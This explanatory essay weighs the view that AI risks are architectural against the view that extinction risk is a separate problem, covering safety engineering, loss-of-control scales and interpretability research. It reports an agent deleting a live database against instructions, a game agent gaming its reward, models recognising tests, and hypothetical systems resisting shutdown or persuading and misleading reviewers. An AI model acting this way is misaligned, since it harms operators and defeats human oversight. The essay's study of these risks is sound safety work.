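# Can better system design solve the risks of AI, or is extinction-level risk a separate problem?

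## What does it mean to say that an AI risk is architectural?

Some people who work on AI safety, many of them software and safety engineers, think the risks of AI come from how people design AI products and the organisations that run them, and expect better design to reduce those risks. This is the architectural view, where "architecture" means the arrangement of a thing's parts and what each part may do. Others, who hold the distinct-problem view, accept that account for most harms but think that one risk, the death of all humans as a result of AI, has features that ordinary systems engineering cannot deal with.

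The two views come from different traditions. Engineers in aviation, missile programmes and nuclear power developed system safety in the second half of the twentieth century. The discipline looks for danger in how parts work together as well as in the parts themselves, and it relies heavily on hazard analysis, a structured method for finding how a system could cause harm. The worry about extinction came from mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and surpass human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In March 2023, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. On 30 May 2023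 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. Three years later the subject became a public quarrel.

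On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his former employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to step in, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Critics objected mainly to the framing. An essay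 in Prospect cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warned that people who write rules around a future fantasy "lose sight of where the real power lies". Coxon's own testimony was narrower than the reaction to it. He had spent four months at Anthropic and was worried about where the industry was heading, but said he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

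### Models, systems and agents

In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions and the computer carries them out. If the program misbehaves, somebody can in principle find the faulty line and correct it. Developers of modern AI instead build a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers, and feed it an enormous number of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the network makes a mistake, so that the network gradually picks up patterns that nobody wrote into it. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the network, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer.

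The trained network, called the model, consists largely of connection strengths, or "weights", and even its developers understand its inner workings poorly. Opacity means that people who need to know why an AI system acts as it does cannot find out. It follows fairly directly from building systems this way, because there is no faulty line of code to look up.

A model does nothing useful until somebody builds it into a system, which includes the model and its tools, permissions, monitors, users and operators. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers can also write "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use memory and operate a web browser or computer. A system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction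 at each step, is called an agent. A reader has a chance to notice a chatbot's error before acting on it, but an agent's error may take effect before anyone looks.

### Three levels of architecture

Computer scientists mostly use "architecture" to mean a model's internal design, such as the number of layers and how information passes between them. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which gives more weight to the parts of an input that matter most to one another. A familiar risk at this level is hallucination, in which a model produces false statements in the same fluent and confident form as true ones. Hallucination results from how developers train models as well as how they design them, so the model level includes both training and design. The engineer Jeffrey Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, calls such flaws "the physics of the component", meaning that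 engineers should expect them and design around them because no patch will remove them.

He has in mind design work at the system level, where architecture covers what the model has permission to access, how it is isolated from other systems, who or what monitors it, and what the system falls back on when the model fails. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that wiped a company's entire live database although its instructions told it to change nothing. An instruction only influences what a model is likely to do. If the operators had given the agent permission to read the database but not to write to it, the deletion would have failed whatever the model produced. Engineers call this rule least privilege, meaning that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires.

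Safeguards are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as permission limits, monitors and human approvals. Designers usually combine several so that one catches what another misses. But several safeguards can fail at once for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure. Snover gives the example of a company that keeps copies of its data in two data centres, both in Miami, where one hurricane can destroy all the copies.

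Institutions also have an architecture, which determines who decides to release a system, who checks that decision and who can stop it. Suppose a company hears that a rival is about to launch and cuts its safety tests short. The model and the software around it may be no worse than before, but nobody with the authority to delay the release has a reason to do so. Coxon feared this kind of pressure, though he had not witnessed its effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers lack strong enough incentives and accountability to adopt them.

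One accident can have causes at every level. In the database case, the model departed from its instructions, the system allowed it to do damage, and somebody had approved that arrangement. What a person calls *the* cause tends to depend on what they can change.

### From practical risk to extinction

A practical risk is a harm that already occurs or is close at hand, that people can observe, and that leaves society able to correct its cause. Prospect's essay lists several that don't require superhuman AI: disinformation, creative work taken without permission, job losses, and power concentrated in a few companies. Practical risks can be severe. Casper and Mindermann include suicides among the incidents that have already happened, in cases where chatbots had reinforced a vulnerable person's beliefs and plans.

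Catastrophes are larger, but humanity survives them. A 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as summarised in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm to society. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths, since a single severe hurricane can pass it but no hurricane on record has killed close to a million people.

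Extinction-level risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Writers have often blurred it with catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that people on both sides of the debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Philosophers also use "existential risk" for outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny. Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping the term for extinction, because that is what the AI debate is mostly about. This narrower definition leaves out permanent tyranny, which someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still fear.

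Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, reverse or halt what AI systems do in time to prevent serious harm. It differs from extinction, since people might lose control of a system and survive, or die out because of a weapon that someone deliberately made with AI's help.

Stix and colleagues compared published definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and covers any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Bengio and colleagues use a much narrower definition, which requires systems to be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The wiped database arguably falls under the European wording,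 as Stix and colleagues note, but clearly does not meet the narrower definition, because people regained control easily. An engineer who says that loss of control has already happened and a researcher who says that it never has may therefore both be describing the same event correctly.

Older industries offer little help in defining "loss of control". In aviation it can refer to an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path, and in nuclear power to either a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source. The Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that the Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI, and that writers generally treat it as the opposite of control.

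Several groups have replaced the single definition with a scale. The top level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is a fundamental compromise of control in which corrective measures no longer work, and the institute expects loss of control to arrive gradually. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that qualified as loss of control, and could put an economic cost on only 12. From these they derived three degrees:

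- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. They set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US national risk assessment.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction.

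The scale is meant to capture both how severe a harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues lacked better data, so they used the same estimate of economic cost for both, and their chart cannot distinguish a short, severe emergency from a milder, longer one. This gap matters to the dispute over architecture because much of the disagreement is about whether a harm can be interrupted.

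### The two arguments

The case for the architectural view fits into three steps:

1. An AI harm has its cause in a design, whether of a model, of the system around it or of an institution.
2. People can change designs.
3. People can therefore reduce the harm by changing the design that causes it.

Snover's version starts from the claim that AI is a component, and that only whole systems can be safe or unsafe. A model that can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog" cannot hurt anyone, however capable it is. If the same model recommends diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor checking, it may kill someone. He wrote the essay after an MIT workshop on STAMP, a safety design method in which users first define the system, its goals and the losses its stakeholders would not accept. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, where he is a fellow, publicised it in March 2026. The computer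 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, reach a related conclusion by a different argument.

The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. People may be able to change a design without knowing which change to make, or without making it in time. Snover acknowledges this, writing that engineers can tell when a hard disk is about to fail, but nobody can yet tell when a model is about to hallucinate. The claim also risks becoming empty unless someone specifies the design and the change. If "design" is defined broadly enough, every AI risk, including extinction, is caused by one, and a defender of the distinct-problem view could accept the first two steps without conceding anything.

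The distinct-problem argument has the same length:

1. Safety engineering relies on learning from failures, and on parts that do not work against the designer.
2. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and a very capable AI system might work against its own safeguards.
3. Ordinary safety engineering therefore cannot handle extinction-level risk, which needs separate treatment.

A machine would not need malice or consciousness to work against its safeguards. The problem starts with the specification, the precise statement of what a system must and must not do, which is hard to get right. Brookings describes an agent trained to collect points in a racing game. Its developers assumed that points meant winning, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This is a harmless case of misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of something other than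 what its developer or user intended. Swoboda and colleagues explain how the same fault could become dangerous. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and its goal stays the same, so a capable system with the wrong goal could come to resist shutdown or correction. If it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion, they might have no second chance to correct it.

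Critics can challenge both halves of the first step. Engineers learn from near misses and from analysis done before anything is built, as well as from disasters, and computer security specialists have always designed against intelligent opponents. Defenders of the distinct-problem view reply that those opponents were human, and that the crucial attempt would have to succeed the first time. Much depends on how well existing methods would work under those conditions.

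### Positions in between

Many people accept only part of each view. One compromise is that practical risks are architectural but extinction-level risk is not, so companies and regulators should use ordinary engineering to address today's harms while researchers treat extinction as a separate problem. Brookings took a similar position in July 2025, arguing that developers must eventually face the extinction problem but that more urgent harms come first. This ordering relied on a judgement that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That judgement has held up poorly, since Casper and Mindermann reported a year later that developers were already using AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

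Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this "distraction argument" premise by premise and found little support for its causal claims. For instance, they saw no evidence that talk of extinction had driven the surge of investment in AI, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. In any case, the argument is about what people should pay attention to, so it could be sound even if extinction-level risk were real and ordinary engineering could not address it.

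Stix and colleagues take a different middle position. They take extinction seriously as a possible outcome, but for now they recommend architectural measures that limit where people deploy AI, what it can access and what it may do. They do not expect these limits to eliminate the danger. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction, so a society that gives AI enough access and authority would have to keep the danger in check indefinitely.

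The compromise that assigns practical risks to engineers and extinction to somebody else is also hard to apply, because the same problem can fall into both categories. Models can now sometimes tell a test from real use, which makes their test results harder to trust. Casper and Mindermann class this kind of behaviour as both a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

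## Why do some engineers hold that better system design is the answer?

The principle behind the architectural view is older than today's AI. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STAMP accident model, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any single component. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she analyses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the lander's legs gave off brief stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for them. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs worked as designed and the software met its requirements. The accident came from the combination, so testing either part more thoroughly on its own would probably have missed the danger.

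Leveson's principle is that safety and reliability are different. A part can meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster. Engineers can also build a safe system from parts they know will fail, and Snover's case for treating AI as an engineering problem depends on this possibility.

### Building with flawed parts

Snover thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a hard disk is safe, even if you know its error rates and its average time between failures. A hospital that keeps its patient records only on one such disk has an unsafe system. If it keeps copies in three distant data centres, checks them for corruption every six hours and switches automatically to a working copy when one fails, the records are far safer, even though the disks are the same.

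His example of a classifier that can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog" supports the same point, but it relies on restricting the system instead of adding copies. Restriction is the strongest part of the architectural argument because a designer who restricts a system tightly enough can know the worst it will do without understanding how the model inside it works.

For systems that need more freedom than this, Snover gives four steps:

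1. *Learn how the component fails.* Disk makers publish failure rates. For AI, engineers mostly have "categories of concern", and Snover considers turning these into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the area.
2. *Decide whether those failures matter in the application.* People can tolerate a chatbot that sometimes invents a film quotation, but not a system that sometimes invents a dose of medicine.
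3. *Detect a failure when it happens*, using logs, monitoring and thresholds for the model's confidence.
4. *Limit the damage*, for example by switching to a simpler fallback or passing the decision to a person.

Snover acknowledges that the last two steps are immature for AI. Engineers have no way to spot hallucinations and have not settled what "graceful degradation", the loss of some functions instead of all of them, would look like in an AI system. The measurements for the first step are also missing, so only the second step is mature. That step still lets a designer do quite a lot, such as using the model only where an undetected hallucination would do little harm.

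### Why Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar position by considering misuse. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a harmful link or attachment. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open a file could be ordinary office correspondence or an attack, depending on whether the file contains malicious software. The model that writes the email has no access to the file, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write any emails.

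They concluded that the main defences against misuse should sit downstream of the model, where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work equally well against emails that people write. A system can also supply context that the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify users and give only verified ones access to outputs that could serve good or harmful purposes, though the proposal is only a high-level framework.

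In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor extended this reasoning to loss of control. They describe the worry as a causal chain in which AI becomes more capable, greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that has the capability to attack a bank has little power if its operators give it no network connection or passwords.

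Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone could do this. They therefore work on alignment, which aims to ensure that a powerful system would not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse misuse has proved brittle, and that organisations decide how much power to hand over, usually after a system has done well in less important work. They also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

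Their approach has the advantage that engineers can check a system's permissions much more easily than its aims. But it works less well for capabilities that are themselves ways to gain power. A system that is good at finding security flaws may gain access that nobody granted it, and one that is good at persuasion may talk somebody into granting it access. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep control without technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, disputes this and argues that technical progress on alignment is urgent.

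### What the limits cost

Most of the control measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from older fields, including system safety, computer security and the study of how people use computers. The table explains six of them and adds what each would cost a company that uses an agent to write software.

| Measure | How it works | Cost for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part of a system gets only the access that its task requires. | The agent can't repair a fault whose cause lies outside the files it may change. |
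| Fail-safe | The system goes into a safe state, chosen in advance, when it malfunctions. | Work stops, perhaps halfway through a task, until someone restarts it. |
| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically when a measurement passes a set threshold. US stock markets gained new ones after the "flash crash" of 2010. | A large but legitimate batch of changes may trigger it too. |
| Reversible actions | Designers arrange the system so that people can undo what it does. | The agent can't send emails to customers or permanently delete old data. |
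| Auditing | Assessors check the system before its release and at intervals afterwards. | Each major update has to wait for a new assessment. |
| Monitoring | People or software watch the system at work and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. | Somebody has to investigate the alerts, including the false ones. |

Two systems built around the same model can differ greatly in how much harm their mistakes could do. Suppose a hospital uses the model to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The model reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs and chooses one of five urgency levels, which a nurse approves or changes. It can't order drugs, send messages or edit records. Every possible mistake consists of giving a patient the wrong level, so a designer could list them all in an afternoon. The worst would leave someone with a deadly infection in the waiting room, and the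 nurse has a chance to prevent that. Even if the model were somehow working against the hospital, it could do harm only by choosing misleading urgency levels.

Now suppose a software company gives the same model write access to its code. There are more than 10^150 ways to fill a single line of 80 characters, so nobody can list the model's possible outputs in advance. Other computers will also later run the code it writes, possibly with permissions the model never had. Engineers can only read and test that code, and hope to notice anything dangerous.

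The limits that make the triage assistant safe also make it less useful. It can't ask a patient another question, suggest that a rash might be a reaction to a new medicine, or point out that three people from the same building have symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning. The hospital could add an output for each of these, but every addition would lengthen the designer's list of possible mistakes. Letting the assistant write free text would make it much more useful, but the designer could no longer list every mistake it might make.

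Human approval involves a similar trade-off. The assistant saves the nurse no time if she examines each patient fully before looking at the suggested level, but her approval adds little protection if she saves time by glancing at the level and accepting it. The problem grows with the volume of work. If the coding agent makes 200 changes a day and an engineer needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews would take more than 33 hours, the full working day of at least four engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring human approval of every action would usually lead people to approve without checking, or else make the system lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer measures between full autonomy and full review, such as monitoring that calls in a person only when needed. However, those measures depend on detection, which Snover considers immature for AI.

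A system with a narrow set of outputs can still be inaccurate. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The tool had learned to use, among other things, whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It was therefore partly predicting diagnoses that had already been made, which was no use as a warning. Because the tool could only issue alerts, it could not act on patients directly, but a hospital that relied on it could still have left sick people untreated. The case also partly supports the architectural view, because investigators could trace this error to a design choice that a developer could change.

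Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour well-controlled AI, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. Their best evidence is the self-driving car industry, where Waymo moved cautiously and came to lead on safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. They think safety helped cause commercial success. But people notice quickly when a car crashes and know which company made it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and market pressure did not make companies careful. Coding agents could resemble either case. An agent that breaks a website loses its customer the same day, but one that introduces a subtle security flaw may look like the better product for months.

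### Precedents and published research

Defenders of the architectural view can also point to the record of other industries. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity developed separate safety sciences that share certain principles. Engineers in all four fields build in redundancy so that one fault does not bring down the whole system. They monitor continuously so that people can notice a deviation and recover from it, and they combine technical standards with rules that change as evidence accumulates. Kasirzadeh also proposes that AI developers and regulators borrow particular institutions, including a confidential database, like aviation's, that lets companies learn from near misses.

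Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that today's fixes will not scale to superintelligence. She writes that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This is a good reply to people who dismiss current safety work as incomplete. It is less convincing about extinction, because aviation improved by investigating crashes, and no one would be left to investigate an extinction. She grants that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges" and treats extinction as a legitimate research topic, but argues that it shouldn't dominate policy.

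In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) systematically reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers to find out what safety researchers study. They searched two large academic databases for work on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, for a total of 2,783 candidates. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

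According to Kasirzadeh, roughly two thirds of these papers proposed a concrete way to reduce a risk or tested one, and only "a very small fraction" dealt explicitly with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning the errors models make when their data is faulty or unusual. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included papers on existential risk and on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward signals.

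The review is good evidence that AI safety was already an active branch of engineering with testable methods, but weaker evidence about how much attention extinction receives. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and largely excluded preprints and company research. It also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers who worry about extinction publish much of their work. The search term "robust" probably favoured ordinary engineering, since machine-learning researchers use that word for any method that copes with messy data. Even a perfect count of papers would show only what researchers chose to study, and a problem can attract few papers either because it is unimportant or because nobody knows how to run an experiment on it.

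### Is safety sometimes a property of the model?

Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with many of their points but rejecting their general rule. In his view, some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. He thought that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either level don't help.

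The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their main claim to misuse, said that it applied less strongly to accidents, and allowed for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them without any context. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still thought developers should make models refuse to make any nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing to write any emails would. By this reasoning, the right place for a safeguard depends partly on the burden it imposes, which is close to Cullen's position.

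Snover's claim that only systems can be safe or unsafe is stricter, and harder to maintain in practice. His own first step is to measure how the component fails. An architect who stores data on several disks needs to know that the disks fail rarely and mostly independently. Similarly, an architect working with AI would want to know whether a model makes random mistakes or consistently tries to get around its restrictions, since these call for very different systems. "Safe" may be the wrong word for such facts, but they are what people who work on model safety are trying to establish.

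The system-level approach also assumes that a responsible person builds the system. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. As The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains, there is normally no monitoring when someone runs such a model on their own computer, and that person can often remove its safety training with moderate effort. The original developer then has no control over the system and little control over the model. Downstream defences, such as email filters, still work because they do not depend on the developer.

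### Two predictions about human limits

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control rests on the idea that AI will not greatly surpass people at tasks that matter for gaining power. Applying this idea in 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people already perform close to the limit.

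Results from 2026 are some evidence against both predictions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This does not refute the persuasion prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had discussed an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and had objected that people often donate voluntarily. A donation costs the donor money, but many donors are glad to have made it, so persuading someone to donate differs from talking them into something plainly harmful to themselves. Winning a debate is even further from the prediction, since changing one's opinion may require no sacrifice. The donation result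 does count against the reasoning behind the prediction, at least for that task. If trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI should not have been able to raise donations so far above the level that professionals reached.

An AI system has won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. This too does not meet the prediction's exact terms. A decisive test would use geopolitical questions and include teams of trained forecasters with their own tools, and the AI would have to win by a meaningful margin over enough questions to rule out luck. Still, the win shows that AI can compete with strong human forecasters, which weakens the claim that people will keep up.

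Of the two, persuasion matters more for system design. Many safeguards rely on a person to approve actions or investigate alerts, and they are less effective if the system can persuade that person. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that the control problem would be much more tractable if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. A designer can reduce this danger by limiting what the system can tell its overseers. The triage nurse sees only a number from one to five, which leaves little scope for persuasion. The engineer who reviews the coding agent's work, however, needs an explanation of each change, which the agent could use to mislead.

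### From cause to remedy

A harm that comes from a system's design is not necessarily easy to fix. On social media, for example, engineers wrote the algorithms that select what people see and could rewrite them at any time. But research on the harms of these algorithms is still contested, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, so it is not obvious what the new version should do. Competition from TikTok has also pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendations.

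The people who bear the burden of a remedy for misuse may not be the people who caused the problem. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was "no technical fix" for misuse, and that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, once anyone can generate a realistic video, everybody has to learn new ways to judge whether a video is real. Sometimes a remedy is available but nobody funds it. In May 2026 they returned to this problem in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in making society more resilient.

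Redesign also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The benefits came only after owners rearranged their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. This was slow because each industry had to work out the new arrangement by experiment.

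Narayanan and Kapoor find this history reassuring because slow adoption gives people time to build in controls. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again said that he expected AI's large effects to unfold over decades. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Narayanan, 2026). He took this possibility seriously but said he wasn't very worried about it. If it happened, engineers might have to redesign their safeguards much faster than factory owners redesigned their factories.

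## Can the opacity of AI models be designed away?

Snover's method for building with flawed parts depends on noticing when a part fails, which is hard when nobody can tell why a model produced a given output. Whether better design can help depends on what stops people from finding out. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished several kinds of opacity in algorithms, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, extended her list to the institutions that govern AI. Four sources matter most here:

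- *Secrecy.* Somebody understands the system but won't share the details. Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check it when ruling on its use in sentencing. A law requiring disclosure would cure this.
- *Lack of expertise.* A defendant who obtained the formula might not understand it. Disclosure still works if the defendant can get help from a statistician.
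- *The complexity of learned computation.* Publishing a model's weights does not reveal why it gave a particular answer. Disclosure only supplies the raw material for an explanation.
- *A gap in capability.* If a system is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to follow even an accurate account of what it is doing. The system may also respond to being examined, for example by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Disclosure can't cure this, and the problem grows as systems improve.

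Rost distinguishes systems mainly by whether they adapt to disclosure. He offers this as a hypothesis, since he compared only six arrangements for governing AI and rated them all himself. The most capable systems in his sample also tended to have weak institutions overseeing them, so he could not separate the effects of capability from those of weak oversight.

He also points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. This supports the architectural view, because opacity is less dangerous while people keep control. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar point and warns that the risks of opacity grow when a system also acts on its own.

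### Models that people can read

The simplest way to avoid opacity is to use a model that people can read. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should do this instead of trying to explain opaque models. She reasoned that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. One of her examples was a replacement for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. It predicted rearrest from a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida.

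In that case, the readable model worked almost as well as the opaque one. But Rudin's claim applied mainly to tables of data in which each column already means something, such as age or income. A single pixel in a photograph means very little, and nobody has written a short list of rules that lets a computer hold a conversation.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, extend the idea to images. One part of the network looks at an X-ray of a knee and scores features that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs. A second part estimates the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can read the scores, correct any errors and see how the estimate changes. In tests on X-rays and photographs of birds, these models came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. However, people had to choose the concepts in advance and label them in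 the training images. Later researchers also found that a score can carry information unrelated to its name, so the "bone spurs" score may affect the estimate in ways that a doctor can't see.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models readable without first choosing the concepts the models would use. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others and may take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. To find out how a model performed a task, they disabled as many units as they could without making it fail, and called what remained a circuit.

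In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this had nine connections. One unit detected quotation marks, another registered whether they were single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The model could still do a task when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit.

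Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure they had not seen before is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

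Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the computing to train an ordinary model cost $100 million, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The tasks they studied were also tiny, each a choice between two possible outputs, and each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

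A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a large share of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, the ordinary model's output changed too. They suggest using this method to study only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. But they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

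### Looking inside ordinary models

Other researchers leave the model as it is and build tools to read its internal states. This doesn't reduce the model's performance, but the explanations are less complete. For example, researchers have traced circuits in commercial models, but Gao and colleagues note that the method doesn't fully explain how those models select which earlier words to use.

A simpler tool is the probe, a classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies false statements. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), probes for lying are reasonably accurate but are less reliable against sophisticated deception and models trained to evade them. Researchers also have to decide what each probe should look for.

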